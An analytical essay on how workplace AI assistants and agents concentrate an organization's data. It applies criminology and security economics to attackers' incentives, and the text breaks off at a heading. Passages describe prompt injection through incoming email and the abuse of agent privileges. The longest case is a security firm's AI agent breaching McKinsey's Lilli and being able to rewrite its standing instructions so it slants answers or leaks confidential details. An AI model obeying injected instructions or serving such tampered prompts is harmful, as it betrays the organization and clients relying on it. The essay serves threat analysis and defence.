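# AI assistants as high-value targets: how concentrating an organization's information changes attackers' incentives

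## Assistants that reach across an organization, and crime as opportunity

A workplace AI assistant answers staff questions using the organization's own data, such as its mail, documents, code and customer records. Organizations adopt these assistants because that information is usually scattered across many programs, and finding anything in it takes time and some knowledge of where to look. Microsoft sells an assistant called Copilot, and OpenAI offers similar functions in the business versions of ChatGPT. Putting so much information behind one login may also make the organization a more rewarding target for both outsiders and its own staff.

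Suppose an employee in the finance office of a software company asks the assistant how much of the marketing budget is left, which supplier contracts renew before March, and which part of the billing code calculates discounts. Within minutes, she has answers drawn from a spreadsheet, a folder of signed contracts and a code repository. Without the assistant, she would have opened three programs and probably written to a colleague or two. Anyone who controls her account can get the same answers, whether a stranger who bought her password or a coworker at her unlocked computer. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a similar range of sources, with ChatGPT preparing a briefing for a client call from Slack messages, emails with the client, call notes in Google Docs and recent support tickets.

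The reach of a break-in is everything the attacker can read or do after compromising one account or system. The payoff is what the attacker expects to gain, after accounting for expense, effort and risk. Reach can grow a great deal while payoff barely increases, for instance if the attacker has no use for most of what the account can access.

### How an assistant gets its data

A language model learns nothing about a particular company's contracts from its general training, so a connector has to find the relevant passages and supply them with the question. A connector is a standing link that lets an assistant read or act in another system, such as mail or a code repository. (OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps".) OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the process. An administrator makes a connector available to the workspace, and each employee then signs in to the outside service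 and approves a list of permissions. When the employee later asks a question, the platform sends the service a small search request that returns only descriptions of candidate files. It then fetches content from the few files the question needs and passes extracts to the model. The files stay in the outside service, but the extracts count as part of the conversation, so the organization's settings for keeping conversations apply to them.

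ChatGPT never sees the employee's password in this arrangement. The platform holds a token, a stored secret that proves a login or a permission and works for whoever has it. OpenAI stores a refresh token and, when a request comes in, uses it to obtain a short-lived access token, which it discards almost immediately after use. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists a typical example, the offline_access permission, which keeps the connection to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, open without a new sign-in for every request. Companies can also build their own connectors on a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* warns that if they leave out this permission, the assistant may lose access when the first authorization expires, and employees may have to sign in again. This convenience depends on a secret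 that stays valid even when the employee is not using the assistant. OpenAI encrypts these secrets and revokes them when, for example, an administrator deletes the user or switches the connector off. It also keeps them out of the text that the model reads, which makes it much harder to trick the model into revealing them.

Microsoft's design relies more on a search index, which Microsoft builds for the whole organization from the text of SharePoint files and for each user from their mailbox. The index represents content as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A search for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor can therefore find the message even if the only related word in it is "elated". Microsoft turns the index on automatically and customers cannot turn it off, though administrators can exclude particular sites. Connectors can add data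 from outside Microsoft's products.

OpenAI's whitepaper describes an index too, under the name Sync. In the administrator-managed version, an administrator signed in once with privileged credentials. The platform then copied extracts from the whole approved collection, along with a record of who could open what, and refreshed both every hour. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, that version is no longer available, and members now connect to Google Drive live. With a live connector, an attacker could steal a token that opens the source, whereas an index gives them a second store of the material to steal, already arranged for searching.

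Assistants also accumulate records of conversations. Microsoft stores each question that an employee asks Copilot, along with the answer and its citations, and administrators can search that history and decide how long to keep it. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that this did not change when Microsoft revised its guidance on 18 August. Organizations can likewise access ChatGPT conversations, including those that draw on connectors, through OpenAI's Compliance API, which is meant for audits and record-keeping. Compliance officers have good reasons to want such records, but anyone else who gains access to them can see in one place what employees thought worth asking about.

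Inherited permissions limit all of this, because an assistant can read only what the logged-in user can read. Copilot returns only material that the employee already has permission to view, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* contains the same assurance. The rule protects against a curious coworker using his own account only as well as the underlying permissions do. These may be looser than anyone intended, and Microsoft advises customers to look for "oversharing" and correct it. A document shared through a company-wide link is added to the personal index of each person who opens the link, not to the organization-wide index. The rule gives no protection against an intruder who has logged in as the employee, because the intruder inherits the same permissions.

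Where one login already opened everything, the assistant gives such an intruder no new access, but it does save work. Someone working by hand would have had to know that the contracts folder existed, find it, and read through it for the renewal dates.

### From reading to acting

An agent is an AI system that also acts through tools, for example by sending mail or changing code. The same product can often be an assistant or an agent, depending on its settings. In ChatGPT workspaces, administrators can enable read and write actions separately for many connectors, and they choose when the system must ask for permission. At the strictest setting, it asks before it reads anything. A looser setting lets it read freely but requires it to ask before making changes, and an even looser one approves "low-risk" actions automatically. Some connectors also have a setting that allows every available action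 without further prompts. OpenAI describes this setting as carrying elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard workspace-wide menu.

An agent may need several approvals before it can take a given action. Microsoft has separate SharePoint permissions for reading files and changing them, but on its consent screen an administrator must accept or refuse the whole request. According to OpenAI, even after that request is accepted, ChatGPT cannot edit a document until a ChatGPT administrator, who may be a different person, turns on the corresponding action.

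An agent can also start work without being asked a question. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, somebody posts in a Slack channel, or a pull request (a proposed change to code) has activity in GitHub. The task runs with whatever access the user's connectors already have, and pauses if an action needs approval. An intruder who controls an assistant can read the company's mail, and may also be able to send mail if the assistant is an agent.

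Attackers can also misuse these systems without taking over an account. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no password, only a way to get text to a system that already has access. OpenAI tests and monitors for such attacks but acknowledges that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk. Tasks triggered by incoming email are an obvious concern, since almost anyone can send an email.

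### Offender, target, guardian

Whether any of this draws more attacks depends on how offenders choose targets, a question criminologists have studied for decades. The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published one of the most influential answers in 1979, in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply during the 1960s while incomes and schooling improved, the opposite of what one would expect if poverty were the main cause.

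Their explanation, routine activity theory, is that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, and that these have to come together at the same place and time. Take away any of them and the crime does not happen. A capable guardian is a person or device whose presence makes an offence less likely. It is seldom a police officer and much more often a neighbor, or somebody who happens to be at home. The theory does not ask where the offender's motives come from. It asks how the ordinary business of working, shopping and traveling puts offenders in the way of unguarded things. (Clarke, whose work comes up below, later drew up a list of what makes goods attractive to thieves, with the acronym CRAVED.)

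After the Second World War, Americans began spending much more of their time away from home. Cohen and Felson measured the change by adding the number of married women in paid work to the number of households without a married couple, then dividing by the total number of households. This ratio rose between 1947 and 1974, and so did the rates of burglary, robbery, assault, rape and homicide. The share of homes that were empty at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Homes also held more goods that a thief could carry. For example, the lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

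Two national series that rise together for a quarter of a century do not prove much, because many other things rose in those years. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, draws heavily on Cohen and Felson's theory, but he says that analyses of national crime rates rarely produce findings useful for prevention, and that close study of specific crimes in specific kinds of places does better. The theory still offers a way to explain how crime can rise without anyone becoming more inclined to commit it, because the targets and the guardians have changed.

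The finance employee's case can be put in that form. Installing an assistant doesn't change how many people would like to steal her company's contracts, but it does change the target, because one account now gives quick access to material from three programs. Guardianship weakens in one respect, because she no longer has to ask a colleague about supplier contracts who might have wondered why she wanted to know. It also improves, because OpenAI logs every call that ChatGPT makes to a connected app, while a conversation in a corridor left no such record. However, Cohen and Felson had in mind burglars and robbers who must physically meet their targets, and criminologists disagree about how well the theory applies to attacks across a network.

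### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention, the practical counterpart to this way of thinking, means reducing specific crimes by changing the setting in which they happen. The criminologist Ronald Clarke developed it from British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on young offenders in hostels and training schools. Whether a youth absconded or reoffended there seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. These findings led Clarke to argue that criminologists had confused explaining crime with explaining the criminal, and had then assumed that controlling crime meant dealing with criminals.

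Clarke defines situational measures as those aimed at a highly specific form of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, so that a wide range of offenders will judge the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable.

Clarke illustrates the need for specificity with Poyner and Webb's study of burglary in a British city. Burglars who wanted cash or jewelry mostly went on foot to older houses near the center. Those who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car to carry the goods and an inconspicuous place to park it. Better surveillance of suburban parking places would hinder the television thieves but make little difference to jewelry thieves in the center. "Attacks on AI assistants" is about as broad a category as "burglary". A thief who wants customer records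 to sell and a competitor who wants to read one bid may take over the same kind of account, but they need different things from it and will face different obstacles.

Situational prevention assumes that offenders make rational choices, an idea Clarke worked out with Derek Cornish. Offenders want ordinary things such as money, status or excitement, and they weigh effort, risk and gain in pursuing them. Their weighing may be crude, because they have little time and poor information. Clarke distinguishes this view from economic models of a criminal who calculates his maximum advantage, which he thinks fit badly with how reckless much crime is. He also separates the decision to take up a kind of crime, which can stretch over a long period, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which is usually quick and depends on the immediate circumstances. Situational prevention concentrates on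 the particular offence.

An offender's choice of target therefore depends on the payoff he expects. If an attacker cannot tell from outside that an account gives access to contracts and code, that access cannot be his reason for choosing it, though it may well affect what he does once he is in.

Clarke's first edition, in 1992, listed twelve techniques for changing a setting to prevent crime, all of which raised the effort or risk of a crime or reduced its rewards. In 1997 he added four that remove excuses. Richard Wortley then objected that a situation can also give a motive to someone who arrived without one, through crowding, frustration or pressure from friends. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, answered that most crime does not arise this way and that prevention can usually take the offender's motivation as given, but they revised the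 list to reflect his point. It now has 25 techniques in five groups, which the College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* lists as increasing the effort, increasing the risk, reducing the rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses.

*Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a chart of the revised list, gives everyday examples. A steering-column lock increases the effort of stealing a car, and a neighborhood watch increases the risk of breaking into a house. Sending bullion in an unmarked truck counts as reducing the rewards because it conceals the target. Efficient queues and polite service reduce provocations. A rental agreement sets out the rules, so a tenant who breaks them can no longer plead ignorance.

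Critics of varied political views complain that situational measures treat symptoms and leave the causes of crime alone. The complaint has less force against a company than against a government, since a company can change its own settings but can do very little about how many thieves there are. A more practical worry is displacement, in which blocked crime moves to another target, place, time or method, although Clarke reports that studies have generally found rather little of it. His evidence needs some discounting because the book is a collection of successes, as its subtitle indicates, and so is a better guide to what situational measures can achieve than to how often they achieve it. In 1997 he also credited baggage screening with virtually eliminating aircraft hijacking, a judgment that is harder to accept without qualification after the attacks of September 2001.

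### What threat models leave out

Security engineers analyze attacks with a threat model, a structured account of what a system holds, who might attack it, by what routes, and what defenses stand in the way. The common methods focus mostly on weaknesses and routes. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is a method of checking each part of a system diagram for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (falsely denying an action), disclosure of information, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of achieving it.

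Applied to the finance employee's assistant, methods like these would identify the refresh token that stays valid overnight, the incoming email that may carry hidden instructions, the folder that someone shared too widely, and perhaps a write action that runs without confirmation. All of these deserve attention, but the methods do not require anyone to ask what an offender would want from the company. The list would therefore be much the same whether the company's files contained plans for a takeover or nothing worth stealing.

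One partial exception is the risk-assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Special Publication 800-30. Assessors using it rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. This helps, but a rating of how determined an adversary is does not explain why he would choose this company over another, or what change in the setting would make him give up. A criminologist in Clarke's tradition would start with a particular theft and ask who would attempt it, what he would gain after accounting for the effort and risk, and which easier targets he would have to pass over.

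## The argument that concentration raises the payoff

An intruder in the finance employee's account gets quick answers from the budget, the contracts and the billing code. It is tempting to conclude at once that her company has become a better target, but several things have to be true together before that follows. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. One compromise of the assistant reaches more than one compromise of the systems behind it.
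2. That reach is worth more to attackers, and not only to its owner.
3. Attackers respond to expected return.
4. Protection does not improve enough to cancel the gain.

Therefore, the assistant draws more attacks, or more effort per attack.

Security specialists have made a similar argument before. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) opposed proposals to guarantee governments access to encrypted communications, partly because whoever stored the keys would become a concentrated target. An assistant is a milder case, since a company chooses what to connect to it.

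Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. An assistant connected to ten archives of old newsletters can reach a lot of information, but none that a thief would want. A vandal who picks targets at random isn't influenced by the expected return. A company that replaces ten badly kept passwords with one carefully guarded login may be safer overall, even though that login gives access to more. The premise about expected return also applies only to the return that attackers can see from outside.

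### The attacker's expected return

The idea that offenders respond to expected return owes its standard form to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring him elsewhere. On this view, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and their basic motives need not differ at all. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

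EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, U converts money into utility, and p is the chance of conviction. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − p × f, the income minus the average punishment.

An attacker who wants a company's data cannot be sure of the income either, so it helps to break Y into parts:

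expected return = p × m × V − c − q × S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds (Becker used p for the chance of conviction). V is the value of everything the attack reaches, m is the share of that value that the attacker can use or sell, and c is the cost of the attack. The last term is the chance of punishment, q, multiplied by its size, S.

The closest published formula, from Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), is for computer theft. It calculates the expected profit from a theft as the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. The paper accounts separately for the cost of finding a way in, because a thief who discovers a flaw in a widely sold product can use it on one customer after another. The same applies to AI assistants, which many organizations buy from the same few vendors. The thief can keep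 profiting from the flaw until defenders notice and repair it. If each theft brings in an average of $40,000 after expected fines and has a one-in-four chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $160,000 to the thief. If the chance of exposure doubles, its value falls to $80,000.

Under Becker's condition, an attack must return more than the attacker's alternatives, not just a positive amount. A thief with time for only one attack will pass over an assistant that would return $10,000 if another company would return $12,000. In the formula for attacks, a small chance of a heavy punishment deters as much as a large chance of a light one, as long as q × S stays the same. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment, and he showed that this implies offenders like risk. For an attacker in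 a country that will not prosecute, q is close to zero, so S hardly matters.

Clarke thought economic models of crime fit badly with how reckless offenders are. Becker had said that his approach did not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and the argument about assistants does not assume them either. It assumes only that better returns tend to attract more offenders or lead the same ones to put in more work.

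### Ten stores or one

Suppose a company keeps its information in ten separate stores, each worth $20,000 to an attacker. An attempt on one store costs $15,000 and succeeds half the time. Assume the attacker can use everything he takes (m = 1) and faces no punishment. His expected return is 0.5 × $20,000 − $15,000 = −$5,000 per attempt, so he doesn't attack.

The company then installs an assistant that can read all ten stores, and guards it better than it guarded the stores. An attack on the assistant costs $30,000 and succeeds only one time in five, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.2 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $10,000.

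| Target | p | m | V | c | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separate store | 0.5 | 1 | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Assistant | 0.2 | 1 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Assistant, better guarded | 0.15 | 1 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Assistant, half the data usable | 0.2 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

The company has doubled the cost of an attack and cut its chance of success by more than half, yet the attack has gone from unprofitable to profitable. The premise about protection includes the word "enough" because better security is sufficient only if it keeps up with the growth in reach.

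The result is also fragile. The attack becomes unprofitable if p falls below 0.15 or if m falls below three-quarters of its original value. A 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid also eliminates the gain.

Whether an attack is profitable also depends on the number of stores. With the assistant's p and c, an attacker would lose $2,000 per attempt if the assistant were connected to seven stores and earn $2,000 if it were connected to eight. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a more general result for financial firms whose AI agents all run on the same underlying model. Attacking the shared model becomes the best choice only when enough firms depend on it for the prize to outweigh the extra cost, and stronger defenses raise that threshold. In the example above, halving p to 0.1 raises it from eight stores to sixteen.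 The proof assumes that the prize grows with the number of firms while the cost of the attack does not, and the paper's parameters are illustrative. It shows that concentration can create an attractive target under these assumptions, but not how often real systems meet them.

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between types of attacker. A criminal seeking profit may prefer many soft targets to one hard one, whereas a state preparing to disrupt a rival hardly cares about cost. The state also does not need to sell anything, so its m may be close to 1. Nagaraj and Lee infer that past attacks, most of them criminal and fairly minor, are a poor guide to the rare catastrophic one. They may be right, but their argument is hard to test against past attacks because it discounts that evidence in advance.

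So far the cost of an attack has been fixed, but attackers choose how much to spend. Suppose each extra dollar raises the chance of success, but by a little less than the one before. The attacker will keep spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to his expected takings. A larger V makes more spending worthwhile, so the same attacker will research the staff for longer or try again after a failure. Concentration could therefore make a company less safe without any rise in the number of attacks, and a simple count of incidents would not show it.

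### Attracting attacks and enlarging losses

Concentration can hurt an organization even if no attacker notices it. If each of the same ten stores has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, whatever it contains, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $10,000. If everything is behind one entrance with the same 5% chance, the expected loss is still $10,000 (0.05 × $200,000), but a single breach loses the full $200,000.

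The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but the chance of losing everything is very different. With ten independent stores, the company has about a 40% chance of losing something in a year and around a one in ten trillion chance of losing everything. With the joint store, it has a 5% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. A company that could absorb a loss of $20,000 but would go bankrupt after a loss of $200,000 should prefer the separate stores. Real stores are seldom independent, however. If a single administrator's password opens all ten, total loss is at least as likely as the theft of that password, and the assistant changes the risk much less than the arithmetic suggests.

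None of this requires any assumption about how attackers think. The claim about attraction is that the 5% itself goes up. If it rose to 8%, the expected loss from the joint store would be $16,000. It is easy to present evidence for one claim as support for the other. A breach through an assistant that exposes a million records is evidence of large losses, but it doesn't show that the assistant attracted the intruder, who might have come for something else and found the assistant on the way.

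The two claims also use different measures of value. The owner's loss includes lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, while the thief gains only what he can use or sell. A breach that costs a company $200,000 may bring the thief $2,000 or nothing.

### How much protection is worth buying

If the owner has more to lose from a joint store, the owner also has more reason to protect it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, supply the usual model of that decision. A set of information has a vulnerability v, the chance that an attack on it succeeds if the firm spends nothing further on security. It also has a potential loss L, which is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to some smaller figure b, with diminishing effect. The net benefit is

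(v − b) × L − z

and the firm should spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

They show that, for two broad families of functions linking spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. A firm that expects to lose $100,000 should spend no more than about $37,000 on further protection, and usually a good deal less. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016), the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many more functions, while Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails. The 37% figure is best treated as a caution against overspending, because the exact number depends on assumptions that no firm can check.

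Their formulas bear on the premise about protection because they imply that pooling information can make it worth protecting. In one of their numerical cases, the potential loss is $400,000 and an unprotected attack is certain to succeed. The best spending is then $100,000, which halves the attack's chance of success. If the firm instead splits the same information into ten stores, each with a potential loss of $40,000, and the formula is otherwise unchanged, the first dollar spent on any one store would prevent only 40 cents of expected loss, so the firm should spend nothing on any of them. Pooling therefore lowers the total of spending and expected losses from $400,000 to $300,000.

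Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that one spam filter maintained for millions of people works better than millions of private ones.

However, pooling also makes an attempt worth more to the attacker. Suppose that the attacker's prize equals the owner's loss and that an attempt is certain to come. Before pooling, an attempt on one store brought in $40,000. After pooling, with the best protection in place, an attempt succeeds half the time and brings in $200,000 on average, five times as much. The owner has still spent money sensibly and is better off by the model's measure. Whether more people attack depends on how much the protection raises their costs, but the model leaves out attackers' costs and holds the chance of an attempt fixed. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they have not modeled a single defense covering several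 sets of information with correlated risks, which is roughly what guarding an assistant involves.

They also exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin cannot sensibly base its decisions on average losses. In the joint store, such a loss becomes likely enough to matter. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou treat separating data as an important part of security. In their example, an imaginary appliance maker keeps employees' social security numbers apart from their names. An assistant connected to both databases can recombine the numbers and names for anyone with permission to access both.

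### Attacks at scale and attacks on chosen victims

The formula describes one attacker considering one target, but most attackers can choose among targets across the internet. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on one of his talks, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. In a non-scalable, or targeted, attack, each victim requires separate work, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of victims.

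Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that a targeted attacker reaches so few people that each must be worth far more than average. This requires value to be highly concentrated and the attacker to be able to see where it is. Wealth is this concentrated, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Most people escape targeted attacks because attacking them would lower the attacker's average takings.

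An assistant concentrates value, but it does not necessarily make that value visible to attackers. They can read a press release announcing that a firm has connected its assistant to every department, but they can't see the permissions of a particular employee's account. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) shows how poor visibility can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose that one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and that an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. He then needs an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Without one, the failures cost him more than the successes bring in, even if the attack works technically.

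Herley also gives the best argument against assuming that reach is worth money. Stealing bank passwords is easy, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need recruits to forward the money in an irreversible form. The shortage of recruits limits the trade, and stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them, so in the formula V is large and m is very small. His examples are mostly consumer accounts, though, and a company may pay to keep its own files private even when no one else would buy them.

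In scalable attacks, the assistant has little influence on who is attacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, point out that such attacks have to be profitable across everyone attacked. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the knowledge is worth. An attacker who sends the same phishing message to a million employees does not know which of them have a powerful assistant. Accounts with such an assistant are more useful once captured, however, so they raise the campaign's average return.

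Language models are weakening the distinction between broad and deep attacks. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers used to choose between breadth and depth because studying a million victims individually was too expensive. The paper tests whether models can do that work, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its hits were false. A language model found over 600, and fewer than one in twenty of its hits were false. The scan cost about $1.50 with the conventional tool and between $60 and $100 with the cheapest models. Without human help, a model also found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague.

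Cheaper attacks can make it more profitable to attack many separate stores than one assistant. If automation cuts both costs in the earlier example to a third, an attempt on a separate store costs $5,000 and makes a profit of $5,000. Attacking all ten makes $50,000, while one attempt on the assistant makes $30,000. The assistant still earns more per dollar spent, so an attacker short of money or time would start with it, but one with plenty of both might prefer the ten stores.

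*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes a patient adversary who seeks the greatest total profit from a large and varied population and has no special interest in any one rich target. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) likewise predicts that automation will make small victims worth extorting, although it reports that ransomware gangs had come to favor high-profile targets over volume, with average payouts above $2 million. An assistant may therefore matter most to attackers who are still limited by their own time, and there may be fewer of them as attacks become cheaper to automate.

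### What the assistant adds to single sign-on and mail

Many companies had already concentrated access before they bought an assistant. With single sign-on, one login opens an employee's mail, files and business software. The mailbox alone holds years of correspondence and receives password-reset links for other accounts. One objection is therefore that an assistant adds no concentration if an attacker could already reach everything from one account.

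The objection is right about the baseline. An attacker's expected return with the assistant should be compared with the expected return without it in the same company. The assistant may multiply V if ten systems each had a separate login. If single sign-on already opened all ten, V barely changes, and any difference in expected return has to come from the other terms.

It can still be large enough to matter. Suppose the single login already reached the full $200,000, at the same cost of $30,000 and with the same one-in-five chance of success. An intruder searching by hand might find and use 40% of the material before being locked out, and would lose $14,000 on average. If the assistant let him find and use 80% in the same time, he would gain $2,000 on average. The login reaches the same material in both cases, so the difference is due to m. If he could have found and used the 80% without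 the assistant, m would have no effect.

The Enron experiment suggests that this advantage is smaller than it appears. An intruder who can copy a mailbox can search it with his own model, and $100 is trivial compared with the other costs of an attack. The company's assistant helps him substantially mainly when he cannot copy the material out, or cannot do so without setting off an alarm. It may also lead him to folders that the employee could open but did not know about.

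An agent raises the payoff more than an assistant that only answers questions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists among attackers' goals using an agent's privileges to do what the attacker cannot do directly. This adds little for an intruder who has the employee's login and can mostly do those things anyway, but it adds a lot for a stranger who can only send her an email. Single sign-on does not help him, because a login system does not act on the contents of a message. Prompt injection gives him a possible route, and it may be very cheap to try. If an attempt costs $100 and a success earns him even a tenth of the $200,000, he breaks even with one success in 200.

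## How much one break-in reaches

In the example of the ten stores, one successful attack on the assistant opened all ten. In practice, what an attacker can reach depends on how they get in. They could break in through the assistant's server, which has its own database, through an employee's account, or through the tokens that the assistant's connectors hold for other systems. Suppose the finance employee's company has 500 staff, and its assistant can search their mail, documents and code.

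| Way in | What limits the reach | What an intruder could open at her company |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's server and database | Whatever the assistant stores, for all its users | The questions and answers of all 500 staff, and any indexed extracts |
| A user's account | That user's permissions in the connected systems | Her mail, the contracts, the billing code and her past conversations |
| A connector's token | The permissions that someone approved for that connector | Her SharePoint files, or the whole company's if an administrator approved broad access |

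The first premise compares the assistant with the systems behind it, so it depends on added reach, which is how much more an intruder could open than the same break-in would have opened if the company had never installed the assistant. The size of a breach doesn't measure this. If an ordinary flaw exposes a large store of data that the company had already gathered for other reasons, the assistant adds nothing.

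Breach reports also tend to mix up what an intruder could have opened, what they did open and what they copied. Reach means only what they could have opened. A researcher who proves they can get in and then stops therefore provides as good evidence of reach as a thief does, though not evidence of whether thieves are interested.

### The server: McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli, which answers employees' questions from decades of the firm's research and more than 100,000 internal documents. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, had an AI agent attack Lilli without a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. It had found public documentation for more than 200 points where other programs could send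 Lilli requests, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 was open to SQL injection, a type of attack programmers have known about for decades, in which the attacker puts database commands into what should be ordinary input.

CodeWall reports that 46.5 million chat messages were within reach, along with 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and research split into 3.68 million passages for Lilli to search. The message figure is high but plausible as a count of what Lilli had stored. McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and CodeWall says it receives over 500,000 prompts a month. With one answer per prompt, that makes about 12 million messages a year.

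McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the vulnerability existed and that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey adds that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorization had accessed client data or confidential client information. This assurance does not cover employees' accounts or Lilli's settings, and the statement does not dispute any of CodeWall's counts.

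The best published criticism of CodeWall's account is *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), which finds the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence, so its counts may be of records the agent retrieved or just totals from the database. The commentary also questions the claimed two hours, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. It notes that CodeWall emphasizes what the agent could reach while McKinsey addresses what anyone accessed, so both may be right. CodeWall told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. That makes a gross error less likely, but it does not mean McKinsey endorsed the numbers.

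The figure of 728,000 files is the weakest. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, refers to file names, and ig.technology reports that McKinsey said the files were stored separately and were never at risk. CodeWall counters that the names alone were sensitive and that the database gave download addresses. If McKinsey is right, an intruder would have had the file names but not the files. A name can still reveal which client is considering which merger, but it is worth much less than the document. The OECD entry also states that no client data was compromised, which goes further than McKinsey's "no evidence". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* more carefully describes the exposure as alleged.

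The commentary describes the break-in as a conventional application security failure on a system that happens to run AI, which is accurate about how CodeWall's agent got in. But the same flaw in a program for booking meeting rooms would have exposed only room bookings. The chat messages existed only because employees had typed their questions into Lilli, and the research passages were in one searchable collection because Lilli needed them there. The assistant did not cause the flaw, but it is the reason the break-in reached much of this data. Inherited permissions did not help, because they limit what an assistant shows a logged-in employee, and CodeWall's agent was reading the underlying database.

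### Changing an assistant's instructions

CodeWall also reports that its agent could have rewritten Lilli's standing instructions, because they were in the same database that the agent could write to. An operator gives a model such instructions before every user's question to control how it answers, which sources it cites and what it refuses to do. CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model. Nobody has reported that anyone changed the instructions.

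An intruder who changes an assistant's instructions can affect its answers to future questions, while one who copies a document alters nothing and gets only what the company had that day. He might add an instruction to favor the lower estimate whenever somebody asks what a certain company is worth. A consultant would have little reason to doubt an answer from the firm's own tool and might pass it on to a client. CodeWall also suggests that an intruder could instruct the assistant to work confidential details into its answers, which employees would then paste into emails and documents for outsiders.

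Once the company closes the flaw, the thief can take nothing more, but altered instructions stay in force until somebody compares them with a copy known to be good. A single break-in can therefore benefit the attacker for months. Someone who sells customer records has no use for slanted advice. A rival bidder might value it highly, but could not easily check that it was working. A small change may never affect the answer the bidder cares about, and making it larger also makes it more likely to be noticed.

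CodeWall's strongest claims about tampering need qualification. It says that a modified instruction "leaves no log trail", but *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* notes that this depends on whether the company logs database changes, keeps earlier versions and looks for odd behavior. CodeWall also says that new instructions could make Lilli ignore access controls, which is possible if only the instructions enforce them. Under inherited permissions, as Microsoft and OpenAI describe them, changing the instructions can't give users a file they aren't allowed to open.

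### The account: OpenAI's employees

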